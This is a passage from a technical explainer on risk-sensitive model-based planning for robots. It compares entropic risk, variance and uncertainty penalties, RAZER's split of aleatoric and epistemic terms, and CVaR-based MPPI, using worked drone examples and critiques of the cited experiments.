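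Many planners could use the mean plus a multiple of the variance as a score in its own right, since both are easy to compute from the particles. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, objects that this score can get worse when a plan's costs fall. Suppose one plan always costs 100, and another costs 100 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The second plan never costs more than the first, but with a variance weight of 0.025, which corresponds to θ = 0.05, it scores 112.5 against the first plan's 100 because the lucky outcome adds to the variance. The entropic risk ranks the two correctly, at 97.9 for the second plan and 100 for the first.

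A variance penalty can also make the best action depend on past rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy chooses whichever reward the agent did not get first, so that the total is always 1. The agent must therefore remember its first reward, and if that was 1, it gives up a second reward of 1 just to keep its total predictable.

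### Planning against an unfavourable forecast

Moehle turned Whittle's principle into a form of MPC for linear systems with convex costs and hard limits. At each step, the controller looks for the sequence of disturbances that would raise the cost most, after subtracting a penalty for how unlikely the sequence is. It then plans as if that sequence were certain.

For the hovering drone with s = 1 and θ = 0.25, the penalty for a gust w is 2w². A drone that knew the gust in advance would move by −(1 + w)/2, at a cost of (1 + w)²/2. The gust that maximises this cost minus the penalty pushes the drone one third of a metre away from the target. The best move against that gust is −0.67, the same move that the exponential cost gave.

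Harder problems have no such formula, so the controller finds the disturbance iteratively. It solves the planning problem for the average noise, calculates how much an extra unit of disturbance would raise the cost at each moment, and makes the disturbance larger where the increase would be greater. For the drone, the successive guesses are 0, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.33. The exact duality requires choosing a whole distribution. Choosing one disturbance sequence is much easier, but in general it gives only a lower bound on the best achievable entropic risk.

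Moehle tested the method on a simulated 5 kWh battery that supplies a building that has solar panels, over two days divided into 300 time steps. Grid power cost 15 cents per kWh at night, 40 cents from 13:00 to 19:00 and 25 cents otherwise. The standard plan started charging in the morning and relied on the afternoon sun to finish charging. With θ = 2, the controller filled the battery in the morning because it planned for higher demand during the hours when power was expensive.

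In simulations with θ at 0, 2 and 5, the risk-averse controllers had fewer very expensive runs. Their average cost was about the same as the standard controller's, which surprised Moehle. This is weaker evidence than it seems that risk aversion doesn't raise average cost, because the standard controller planned for average demand and ignored the noise, so it did not minimise expected cost on a problem with battery limits. A planner that averaged over many demand forecasts might also have charged the battery early, even without an exponential cost.

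### A robot in a crowd

*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) adds entropic risk to a sampling-based planner. The planner steers a robot through a crowd using Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts many possible paths for each pedestrian. Every 0.4 seconds it draws 30 futures covering the next 4.8 seconds, and every 0.1 seconds it replans using them. It starts from the best of a few simple candidate plans and looks for a brief change in the controls that would lower the entropic risk. This calculation weights each future in proportion to exp(θJ), so the bad ones dominate.

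The cost combines distance from a reference path, control effort and a smooth penalty around every person that peaks at 100 per second. The main comparison was between θ = 0 and θ = 1. With 30 samples and θ = 1, entropic risk is always within 3.4 (the natural logarithm of 30) of the worst sampled cost. That gap is small on this cost scale, so the planner with θ = 1 was close to minimizing the worst cost among its 30 sampled futures.

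Nishimura and colleagues ran each setting 100 times in three scenes, using recorded pedestrians who did not react to the robot. Risk aversion cut the standard deviation of the closest distance to a person by 11% in the scene with 16 pedestrians and by 12% in the scene with 8. The reduction was 24% in the densest scene, which had 36 to 54 people present at once, but there the robot could not get close to its goal. With that many people, at least one of the 30 predicted futures probably blocked almost any route.

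Nishimura and colleagues compared changing θ with reshaping the cost in a simpler simulation, where a robot and a person approached the same crossing. They varied θ, the height of the collision penalty, or its width, with 100 runs per setting. All three adjustments increased the closest distance between the robot and the person, but only a higher θ consistently made the robot more likely to stop and let the person pass.

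A defender of the average can accept this result, because taking the exponential is one way to reshape the cost. But the exponential applies to the total cost over the whole trajectory, whereas designers usually adjust penalties at single moments. In this experiment, adjusting those penalties did not produce the behaviour that the exponential did.

A real robot also drove among five people, five times per setting. When the forecasts left out how people would respond to the robot, the robot was unsafe at θ = 0 and too cautious at θ = 1. When the forecasts accounted for the robot's planned motion, there were no collisions at either value, and θ = 1 gave the best average performance. Five runs are very few, but better predictions seem to have mattered at least as much as the risk measure.

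### Setting the price

Rigter argues that adding large penalties makes an already difficult design problem harder. A badly chosen penalty can cause irrational behaviour, and it hides what the controller is optimising. The break-even question above is a fair reply for a single, well-defined crash, but it works less well when a penalty applies at every time step, because a drone that scrapes along a wall for ten steps is then penalised for ten crashes.

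A high crash cost also makes the estimates noisier. At a crash cost of 5,005, Plan B's cost has a standard deviation of about 1,090, so the mean of 20 particles has a standard error of about 244, while the plans' everyday costs differ by about 5. Any plan with a crash among its particles loses, and the crash cost has no effect on how the others rank.

The exponential replaces many penalties with one parameter, θ, but θ is no easier to choose. A suitable value depends on the unit of cost. Doubling every cost in Plan B while keeping θ at 0.05 more than triples the entropic risk, from 43.1 to 140.1. This disproportionate increase is one reason that entropic risk, unlike conditional value at risk, is not a "coherent" risk measure.

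A θ that seems reasonable for small gambles can also lead to absurd choices on larger ones. At θ = 0.05, the planner rejects any even-odds gamble that could add 14 to the cost, however much the other outcome would save. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this for expected utility. Someone who would turn down, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

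Some philosophers conclude that expected utility theory is wrong. A person may enjoy a second cup of coffee as much as the first and still prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility can represent that preference only by giving the second cup less value than the first. Similarly, an engineer could count every euro of damage equally and still want a machine with predictable bills. The usual reply is that utility summarises preferences and need not measure enjoyment or money. This reply preserves the theorem, but it means the engineer can't take the cost function directly from repair bills.

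### When no rollout crashes

Neither a higher crash penalty nor the exponential can help when no particle crashes. But reshaping the cost has an advantage over other ways of combining the same 20 costs, because a smooth cost can rise before anything fails. Nishimura and colleagues counted any distance below 0.4 metres as a collision. Their penalty is about 67 per second at that distance and still about 8 at 1 metre, so a rollout that narrowly misses someone also gets a high cost. The drawback is that the robot also keeps away from people it could have passed safely.

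### Uncertainty without agreed odds

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes gambles with known probabilities. Gusts come close to meeting this assumption if the drone has enough flight data, but ensemble disagreement does not. If four of five networks predict a cost of 5 and the fifth predicts a crash costing 100, PETS treats the crash as 20% likely. That figure depends on how many networks the designer chose to train and what data each one happened to get.

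The standard reply comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a similar set of axioms chooses as if they had definite probabilities in mind, even when nobody knows the true odds. On this view, the designer should use the best available estimate of the odds and average as before.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the classic objection. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black and yellow in unknown proportions. To win $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies a probability below one third for black and the second implies the same for yellow, but the two must add up to two thirds, so no single set of odds fits both choices. Both choices do fit a rule that judges each option by its lowest expected utility over all the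 odds that the evidence allows. A planner following this rule would score each plan by the highest expected cost that any of its networks predicts. Rigter warns that such rules can sacrifice performance in nearly every case to improve it in a very unlikely one.

Entropic risk is a partial answer because it already guards against errors in the model's probabilities. But it still starts from those probabilities, and it makes the same allowance for error however well they are known. At θ = 0.05, the split ensemble above has an entropic risk of 68.5, and so does a plan with a 20% chance of a fatal gust under a perfectly known model.

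Those two plans call for different treatment in a fleet. The effects of gusts average out over 100,000 flights. But if the fifth network is right, every flight crashes until someone changes the model, and if it is wrong, none does. To make the planner distinguish these cases, a designer has to measure how much the networks disagree before pooling their costs.

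## Penalising predicted uncertainty along the plan

A designer can also make a plan pay for uncertainty directly. The reasoning is that a controller should stay out of places where it cannot predict what will happen, even if its cost function contains no warning about them. The planner keeps its usual cost and adds a penalty for every step of the horizon:

score = predicted cost + γ × [σ(1) + … + σ(H)],

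where σ(t) is the standard deviation of the predicted state at step t, H is the horizon and γ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The uncertainty penalty depends on the spread of predicted states, whereas entropic risk depends on the spread of costs and so reacts only to bad outcomes that turn up in the rollouts. A probabilistic network outputs a variance for every state and action, so the planner can penalise a gusty stretch even if none of its particles crashed there.

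### Pushing a box around an uncertain region

Arruda, Mathew and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, added this term to MPPI for a robot that pushes a box across a table. The box's final position depends on small differences in friction or shape, and a push with an unpredictable result can leave it in a position from which the robot cannot recover.

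The model is an ensemble of ten networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the box's next position and orientation. MPPI rolls each plan out once, following the average of the ten predicted means. The cost of each step is the sum of the uncertainty penalty γσ, a weighted squared distance from the target, and a penalty on control effort. Because the rollout follows only the mean, uncertainty affects the score only through γσ.

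Arruda and colleagues tested a real two-armed Baxter robot without the penalty, setting γ to zero. They trained the ensemble on 326 real pushes. From one starting position, the robot brought the box close to the target in 8 pushes when it planned with the learned model and 13 when it planned with a physics simulator. This shows that the learned model is good enough to plan with.

They tested the penalty only in simulation because avoiding uncertain regions needs a larger workspace, and the Baxter's arm sometimes could not reach the positions that the planned pushes required. With the penalty weight γ set to 0, the simulated box went straight to the target through a region where the model was uncertain, but with γ = 115 it went around that region. They switched the penalty off after the first 150 pushes. The planner looked only two steps ahead, so it could not compare a whole detour with a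 whole direct route, which may be why the weight needed such careful handling.

Arruda and colleagues' second algorithm avoids the trade-off by first finding a path with low total uncertainty from start to target. MPPI then follows that path without an uncertainty penalty. They report that this performed significantly better, but for both algorithms they show only a few plotted trajectories and give no success rates.

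*Keep it Simple* (2021) uses a similar penalty in MPPI for a different purpose. Its controller plans with a deliberately simple model that is accurate in only part of the state space, and the penalty keeps the system in that part. Without the penalty, the controller would plan as if the model were accurate everywhere.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

In Arruda and colleagues' penalty, σ² is the total variance, which is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) also defines σ² this way. The sum does not distinguish between the two parts, although the difference matters for control.

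Suppose a drone can fly through a gusty alley or an unfamiliar courtyard. In the alley, all the networks predict the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres at each step. In the courtyard, each network predicts a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres, but their means differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The total standard deviation is 0.50 metres in the alley and 0.51 in the courtyard, so the penalty is almost the same. Yet a few flights through the courtyard would probably show which network is right, whereas more flights through the alley would not reduce the spread caused by the wind.

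### RAZER's three terms

RAZER (risk-averse zero-order trajectory optimisation, where "zero-order" means that the search needs no derivatives) gives the two kinds opposite signs. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2022) published it in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*; *Mind the Uncertainty* is the same paper under another title. It keeps the PETS planner and its average cost, and adds three terms:

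- aleatoric penalty: +w_A × the sum over steps of √V_A
- epistemic bonus: −w_E × the sum over steps of √V_E
- safety penalty: +w_S × the number of steps at which the predicted probability of a violation exceeds δ

At each step, the planner passes each particle through one network, which outputs a variance. V_A is the mean of these variances over the particles.

V_E needs extra rollouts because RAZER uses TS1, which rules out grouping the particles by network. Vlastelica and colleagues therefore also run one noise-free trajectory per network, in which the network's predicted mean next state becomes its next input, up to the horizon. Without the noise, the five trajectories separate only if the networks disagree. V_E at each step is the variance among the networks' predicted means plus the variance among their predicted variances.

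With both weights set to 1, the alley adds 0.5 to the drone's score at every step. The courtyard adds 0.1 for its noise and subtracts 0.5 for the disagreement, a net change of −0.4. A planner with the lumped penalty would be indifferent between the two, while RAZER chooses the courtyard.

The safety penalty combines both kinds of uncertainty because a collision does the same damage whichever kind made it hard to predict. At each step, the planner fits a Gaussian to the particles and calculates how much of its probability lies inside a forbidden box. For example, if a robot must keep its body below 0.3 metres and the particles' heights have a mean of 0.2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the predicted probability of a violation is 2.3%. This triggers the penalty if the threshold δ is 1%, but not if it is 5%.

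This calculation partly makes up for a small number of particles. With 20 particles and those heights, there is a 63% chance that none of them crosses the limit. An average over particles would then put the risk at zero, while the fitted Gaussian would still put it at roughly 2%. This works for the tail of a smooth distribution, but it would not help with Plan B, whose rare crash lies far from its usual outcome. If no particle crashes, the Gaussian is fitted only to outcomes without a crash and misses the risk too.

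### Why the signs differ

A planner can avoid aleatoric uncertainty only by steering the system elsewhere. Vlastelica and colleagues assume that noisy regions are hard to control and therefore worth avoiding. Epistemic uncertainty disappears once the system visits the unfamiliar place and the networks train on data from it. Penalising epistemic uncertainty would preserve it, because a drone that avoids the courtyard never collects the data that would bring the networks' predictions into agreement. The bonus for epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks as the data come in.

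The bonus also depends on separating the uncertainty that more data can reduce from the uncertainty that would remain. A planner that rewarded total uncertainty would keep returning to the windiest place it had found, because outcomes there never become predictable.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty can require robust control even after more data has been collected, while epistemic uncertainty can justify either gathering information or restricting what the system may do. Restriction matters if the machine could be destroyed the first time it enters the courtyard. RAZER relies on the safety penalty to handle that danger. This helps if the networks disagree there, because disagreement widens the fitted Gaussian and raises the estimated probability of a violation. If they agree on a wrong prediction, the safety penalty fails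 too.

### Four simulated tests

Vlastelica and colleagues built BridgeMaze to study the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A cube must cross a lava pit by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls and is the safest and longest. The lower bridge is shorter but has no walls. The middle bridge is the shortest, and random side winds blow across it.

The first experiment tested the epistemic bonus. PETS found a route over the lower bridge, kept using it and collected little data elsewhere. With the bonus, the agent visited more and more of the maze, and a larger w_E led to wider coverage.

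The second experiment tested the aleatoric penalty. Both planners used the same model, trained on data that the bonus had helped collect. Over 50 runs, PETS reached the goal 58% of the time. It sometimes tried to cross the middle bridge, and the stronger gusts usually blew it off. As w_A increased, RAZER's success rate rose to 96%. At still larger values, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly, and its reward fell.

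The task penalised falling into the lava by 1 per time step. Someone who favours scoring plans by their average outcome would have increased that penalty first, and Vlastelica and colleagues did not test whether doing so would also have kept PETS off the middle bridge.

The noisy half-cheetah is the simulated running robot from the PETS experiments, with random noise added once its forward speed exceeds 6. (The noise is added to the actions according to the paper's main text, but to the simulator's state according to its appendix.) PETS and RAZER both learned their models from scratch. The danger affected PETS's scores only when one of its particles happened to fail, so PETS sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than RAZER. The aleatoric penalty acted as a speed limit without anyone having to specify one.

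In a variant with a virtual ceiling at a height of 0.3, RAZER also exceeded the limit much less often than PETS. PETS applied the same penalty for hitting the ceiling but averaged it over particles, so the difference probably comes from RAZER's fitted Gaussian and threshold.

In the pick-and-place task, a robot arm has to move a box across a table while noise loosens and tightens its grip everywhere except near the target. The shortest route is to lift the box at once and carry it in a straight line, but the arm often drops it that way. With the aleatoric penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only in the noise-free area. Over 100 runs, it dropped the box less than 20% of the time even under considerable noise.

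The last test used a model of Solo8, a small four-legged robot, which had to stand up and lean towards two target points without touching a fragile object. With the safety penalty, the robot almost always avoided the object, whereas with PETS it did not, but the penalty made it track the target points slightly less accurately.

The arm and Solo8 tests did not use a learned model. The planner used independent noisy copies of the simulator instead of the five networks, so its model matched the dynamics and noise exactly. These two tests show that a planner can benefit from correct uncertainty estimates. Only the other two tests, both fairly simple simulations, address whether an ensemble trained on limited data can supply such estimates.

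Each term in RAZER improved on PETS, which has no such term, but no experiment compared RAZER with a single lumped penalty like the one Arruda and colleagues used. The experiments therefore don't establish the abstract's claim that separating the uncertainties is "essential".

### What δ means

The paper is inconsistent about δ. In the formula, a step incurs the safety penalty when its predicted probability of a violation is greater than δ. Raising δ therefore penalises fewer steps and should make violations more frequent. According to the caption to the half-cheetah results, however, violations become rare as δ increases.

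The δ of 0 listed for BridgeMaze is also odd. A Gaussian gives every region a nonzero probability, so under the formula a threshold of zero would penalise nearly every step of every plan, and the penalty would no longer separate safe plans from dangerous ones. The caption and the setting would both make sense if the code treated δ as the required probability of staying safe, with 0 meaning no requirement, but Vlastelica and colleagues do not state this. In the formula as printed, a smaller δ is stricter.

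### Penalising ignorance

In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) define a region as unsafe if the model's epistemic uncertainty there is too high, and they penalise plans that enter it. RAZER, by contrast, rewards epistemic uncertainty.

Their planner is also PETS with a modified CEM score. It uses TS∞ and computes the variance over the particles for every state variable at every step. Because predictions always spread out towards the horizon, it divides each variance by the typical variance at that depth of the rollout. It then adds β times the average of these ratios to the plan's cost (they write the score as a reward and subtract). RAZER does not normalise in this way, so the far end of the horizon can dominate its penalty and its bonus.

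Radic Webster and Flach call the result epistemic but concede that it does not fully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the variance over all the particles includes each network's random noise. They mention in a footnote that grouping the particles by network gives a cleaner estimate, but their planner does not use it.

The penalty was first tested on balancing a pole on a cart. The training data came from random actions, with every transition removed in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, and the networks stayed fixed after training. With the penalty, the agent spent less time in the deleted region, and its results varied less between runs, but it also earned less reward. A larger β strengthened both effects. A second test, with a swinging pendulum, followed the same design, and both tests used only three random seeds.

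The experiment shows that the planner can detect and avoid unfamiliar states, but it does not show that avoiding them prevents damage, because nothing harmful happened in the deleted regions. The planner earned less reward because it avoided those states.

The conflict with RAZER is smaller than the opposite signs suggest, because RAZER explores to collect data for retraining its networks, whereas Radic Webster and Flach planned with networks that would never change. New data could not improve their planner's predictions, so they had no reason to add a bonus for exploring.

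Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, tested both penalising and rewarding predicted uncertainty with a fixed model, LeWorldModel, on four simulated tasks. They used 100 random seeds per setting and 50 episodes per seed. To get a spread of predictions from a deterministic network, they rolled out each plan four times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They scored each plan by the squared distance between the average final prediction and the goal, plus or minus a multiple of the variance among the four final predictions.

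Rewarding the variance lowered success on every task, by 3.5 to 54.7 percentage points with a weight of 10 and by 13.0 to 78.1 points with a weight of 50. Penalising it had small and mixed effects. On Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, a penalty weight of 50 raised success by 3.3 points. On PushT, which involves pushing a block into place, a weight of 3 raised success by 1.4 points and a weight of 50 lowered it by 4.5. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, a weight of 50 lowered success by 13.4 points.

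Because the cost is a squared distance, a penalty weight of 1 gives the expected cost. A weight of 0 ignores the spread, and only weights above 1 are risk-averse. Zhang and colleagues mostly report weights far above 1, so some of the losses may come from penalising the spread too heavily.

To test what happens when the model can learn, they also removed all training episodes that entered one corner of TwoRoom and placed the goals there. Planning with the fixed model succeeded 37.2% of the time. Updating the model on what the agent observed raised this to 56.0%, compared with 46.4% for sham updates with shuffled targets. Penalising disagreement did not reliably make up for the missing data, since it steers the planner away from the unfamiliar corner it needs to reach.

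Penalising uncertainty that comes from a lack of data can still help considerably. *ProTrav* (2026) adds uncertainty about terrain height to the cost that MPPI uses to steer an off-road robot. Near a cliff, ordinary MPPI succeeded in 20% of runs, while the version with the penalty succeeded in 80–90%, depending on the penalty's weight. On a densely observed mountainside, changing the weight made little difference because there was hardly any uncertainty to penalise. The cliff is a favourable case for the penalty because there is often a drop where the sensors cannot see the ground beyond an edge.

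*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) relies even more heavily on the penalty. Its MPPI planner for a four-legged robot replaces the usual cost for obstacles or rough ground with a learned map of epistemic uncertainty.

### Separation in planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty use the result differently. The planner in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and adds bonuses for uncertainty in the reward, the dynamics and the value estimate. It isolates epistemic uncertainty only for the reward and uses plain ensemble disagreement for the other two. Nabail and colleagues describe this disagreement as a mixture of both kinds and found it sufficient in their experiments.

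*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts rollouts to regions where epistemic uncertainty is small, instead of penalising or rewarding that uncertainty. At each step, it samples the system's noise once and measures how uncertain the next state remains with that noise fixed. The learner therefore never trains on the parts of a rollout that the model could not predict.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) penalises model uncertainty when judging whether a behaviour is safe and rewards it when choosing what to explore. On a simulated cart and pole, stronger pessimism made the agent satisfy its safety constraints more consistently without a significant loss of performance. This design suggests that whether to penalise or reward uncertainty depends on the decision being made, not only on the kind of uncertainty.

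In *TRIAGE* (2026), a robot controller responds differently to two signals. It tries to recover better observations when the sensor readings look abnormal, and adapts its control when the robot moves differently from what five trained networks predict. The two signals had almost no correlation (0.048) across 21,324 detections. The paper calls the first signal aleatoric and the second epistemic, but neither matches the usual definition. A faulty camera is not irreducible noise, and the second signal is an error measured after the robot has moved, so a planner cannot know it in advance.

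Other papers question whether a planner needs to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) computes both parts but plans with their sum. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) argues that MPPI often needs the aleatoric part (the spread of likely futures) first, and that ensembles can be too slow for a control loop.

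Latent world models make the split harder. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the variance predicted by a common type of latent model did not accurately reflect the noise in the dynamics. RAZER's penalty would be unreliable on such a model, because it relies on the network's output variance being accurate.

Feng and colleagues run into a different difficulty with the hidden fridge. They treat several samples from one stochastic model as an ensemble. The model represents the fridge's position as random, so RAZER would class the spread as aleatoric and something to avoid. But the spread reflects missing information, which the robot could get by glancing around the kitchen.

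### Variance, entropy and cost

A planner can also measure spread by entropy, which RAZER allows for its aleatoric penalty. For a Gaussian, entropy and standard deviation always rank a single variable's uncertainty in the same order, but they grow at different rates. If the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1 metre, a penalty on the standard deviation becomes ten times as large, while the entropy rises by only 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Vlastelica and colleagues found that using the variance directly made the planner much more risk-averse and was easier to tune.

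Because of the logarithm, doubling a standard deviation of a millimetre adds as much entropy as doubling one of a metre. When there are several variables, an entropy penalty can therefore depend largely on differences in spread that don't matter.

Entropy penalties are more common in systems that train a policy. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) penalises the average unpredictability of the agent's path through its states. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trains a second network to predict each action from the previous action and the states on either side of it, and uses this network to penalise behaviour that is hard to predict. Both treat predictability as a goal in its own right.

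A weakness of all these penalties is that they measure the spread of states but ignore the states' costs. They would penalise the drone with eight equally good landing patches for its uncertainty, although it doesn't matter which patch it lands on. With a quadratic cost, they also count the spread twice, because the average cost already includes it.

Vlastelica and colleagues considered measuring the spread of costs instead but rejected it, mainly because the model should serve many tasks and an uncertainty measured in costs loses its meaning when the task changes. This argument is convincing for the epistemic bonus, which is meant to improve the model. They admit that the argument is most questionable for the aleatoric penalty, which affects only the current plan, and the planner can recompute that plan's costs whenever the task changes.

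Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, reached the opposite conclusion with a full-size off-road vehicle. They found that a direct penalty on uncertainty was difficult to tune across varied terrain. A fast vehicle's position is always uncertain, but that does not matter in an open field, so a penalty weight that suits driving beside a ditch is too cautious in the open.

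Gibson and colleagues' controller instead passes the uncertainty through the cost function. At every time step of an MPPI rollout, it evaluates the cost at the predicted mean and at a point on either side of it for each of four directions of uncertainty in position, heading and speed, then keeps the highest of these nine costs. The same uncertainty can therefore add a great deal to the cost next to a ditch but nothing in an open field. They report that the vehicle drove faster and more safely than under their earlier system, although that system used hand-written speed limits near obstacles rather than an uncertainty penalty.

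## Scoring a plan by its worst outcomes

Gibson and colleagues' controller scores a plan by the highest of several possible costs, so the score is unaffected by good surprises or by any uncertainty that cannot raise the cost. A penalty on the variance of states can count an unexpectedly quick arrival against a plan, even though that is no reason to avoid it. A planner that uses particles can also focus on the worst outcomes by sorting the costs that PETS averages and scoring the plan by the highest ones.

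### Value at risk, CVaR and the maximum

The designer chooses a fraction q of outcomes to treat as the bad ones, such as the worst 10%. Planners mostly use one of these scores:

- Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that the plan exceeds with probability q or less.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes. Some papers call it average value at risk.
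- The maximum is the highest predicted cost, whatever its probability.

Plan A scores 10 on all of them. For Plan B at q = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes contains all the crashes (5%) and some of the ordinary flights (45%), so its CVaR is (0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 5) / 0.5 = 14.5. Smaller values of q leave out more of the ordinary flights:

| q | VaR of Plan B | CVaR of Plan B | Maximum of Plan B |
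|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

VaR is the threshold where the bad outcomes begin, so it doesn't depend on how bad they get. If the crash had a cost of a million, VaR at q = 0.1 would still be 5, while CVaR would rise to about 500,000.

At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, 9.75, and it rises towards the maximum as q shrinks. Because the two plans have such similar means, the planner chooses Plan A at any q below 0.95. Unlike θ in entropic risk, q has no unit, so measuring costs in cents instead of euros doesn't change any decision. Some papers label the worst 10% as a level of 0.1, and others as 0.9.

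A small q also discards information about ordinary outcomes. At q = 0.05, Plan B scores 100 whether its ordinary flights have a cost of 5 or 50. This is a good reason to keep ordinary performance in the score and use CVaR as an extra term or a limit, as several of the planners below do.

### CVaR as an ordinary average

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR much easier to optimise:

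CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(J − t, 0)] / q }.

The formula takes a trial threshold t and adds the average amount by which the cost J exceeds t, divided by q. For Plan B at q = 0.1, t = 0 gives 97.5, t = 5 gives 52.5 and t = 10 gives 55. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(J > t)/q times that amount. The sum therefore falls while P(J > t) is above q, and then rises. Its minimum is at the value at risk, where it equals the mean of the tail.

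The formula contains only ordinary averages, so an optimiser can estimate it from samples and choose t together with the plan.

CVaR, like entropic risk, has an imaginary adversary. This adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. At q = 0.1, it multiplies the crash probability by ten, from 5% to 50%, and the score becomes 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5. A designer who suspects that the model understates the crash probability by up to a factor of ten would arrive at the same score.

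### Coherence

Four financial mathematicians, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, proposed in 1999 that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy four axioms. They called such measures coherent. For costs, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that never costs more than another, whatever happens, does not get a worse score.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.
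- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the score of two plans carried out together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.

Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone brought these axioms into robotics with *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). They argued that a robot assesses risk rationally only if its risk measure satisfies these axioms and two others. Roboticists often cite this argument when they choose CVaR, which is coherent for every q.

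Several other scores violate at least one of these conditions. The mean plus a multiple of the variance violates monotonicity, as in Rigter's example of the penalised lucky outcome. Entropic risk violates positive homogeneity. VaR violates subadditivity. At q = 0.05, one flight under Plan B has a VaR of 5, but two independent flights have a 9.75% chance of at least one crash, so the VaR of their total cost is 105, which is more than the 10 obtained by adding their separate VaRs. A designer who checked only the VaR of each flight would miss the risk of a crash.

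The axioms do not determine how cautious to be, because the mean and the maximum are also coherent. They also leave out the independence axiom behind expected utility, which CVaR violates. At q = 0.5, the planner prefers Plan A, which scores 10 against Plan B's 14.5. Now suppose the operator has a 50% chance of cancelling the flight, at zero cost. The worst half of the outcomes is then all the cases in which the drone flies, so CVaR is the average over those cases. Plan B scores 9.75 against Plan A's 10, so the planner chooses Plan B, which it would reject if the flight were certain. Someone who accepts the case for expected utility will consider this a flaw, even though CVaR is coherent.

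### Two particles in the tail

With 20 particles and q = 0.1, the estimated CVaR is the mean of the two highest costs. For Plan B, this mean is 5 if no particle crashes (36% of the time), 52.5 if one does (38%) and 100 if two or more do (26%). The estimate has a standard deviation of about 37, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary average of the same particles. It is also slightly too low on average, at 48. At q = 0.05, the tail contains only one particle, so the score is the highest cost in the sample.

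The planner can still choose well with this much noise. One crash among the particles is enough to make Plan B look worse than Plan A, so the planner picks Plan A in 64% of direct comparisons.

CEM can still pick plans that score well only because their sampled particles were lucky, even with a tail score. If half of its 500 plans are copies of Plan B, each with its own 20 particles, about 90 of them will show no crash and score 5 at any q, which is enough to fill all 50 surviving places. As with the average, the remedies are many more rollouts per plan or shared random draws.

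### Risk-aware MPPI on a race track

Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, took the expensive option of hundreds of extra rollouts per plan. Their controller adds a test under disturbances to ordinary MPPI:

1. Sample 1,024 plans by adding noise to the current best guess.
2. Roll each plan out once through the noise-free model and record its cost S.
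3. Roll the same plan out another 300 times with random disturbances in the dynamics, and add up a separate risk cost along each rollout. In the experiments, this is the usual cost of leaving the track, hitting an obstacle or straying from the centre line.
4. Average the worst fraction q of the 300 risk costs to estimate the plan's CVaR.
5. If the CVaR is above a threshold, add ten times the CVaR to S. Otherwise leave S unchanged.
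6. Weight the plans exponentially by their adjusted costs, as in ordinary MPPI, and execute the first action of the weighted average.

(An optional step before the fourth stretches the risk costs around their mean, which makes the controller more sensitive to q.)

At q = 0.1, the tail of 300 rollouts contains 30 outcomes instead of two. For Plan B, this would cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 37 to about 12 and make the chance of seeing no crash negligible.

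The penalty almost excludes plans whose CVaR is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, one of the values tested, a plan just above the threshold receives a penalty of at least 6, which divides its weight by about 28 million at the paper's setting of λ = 0.35. A plan just below the threshold receives no penalty, so the disturbances don't affect how the controller compares it with other plans. If every plan is above the threshold, the controller can still choose among them because the penalty grows with the CVaR.

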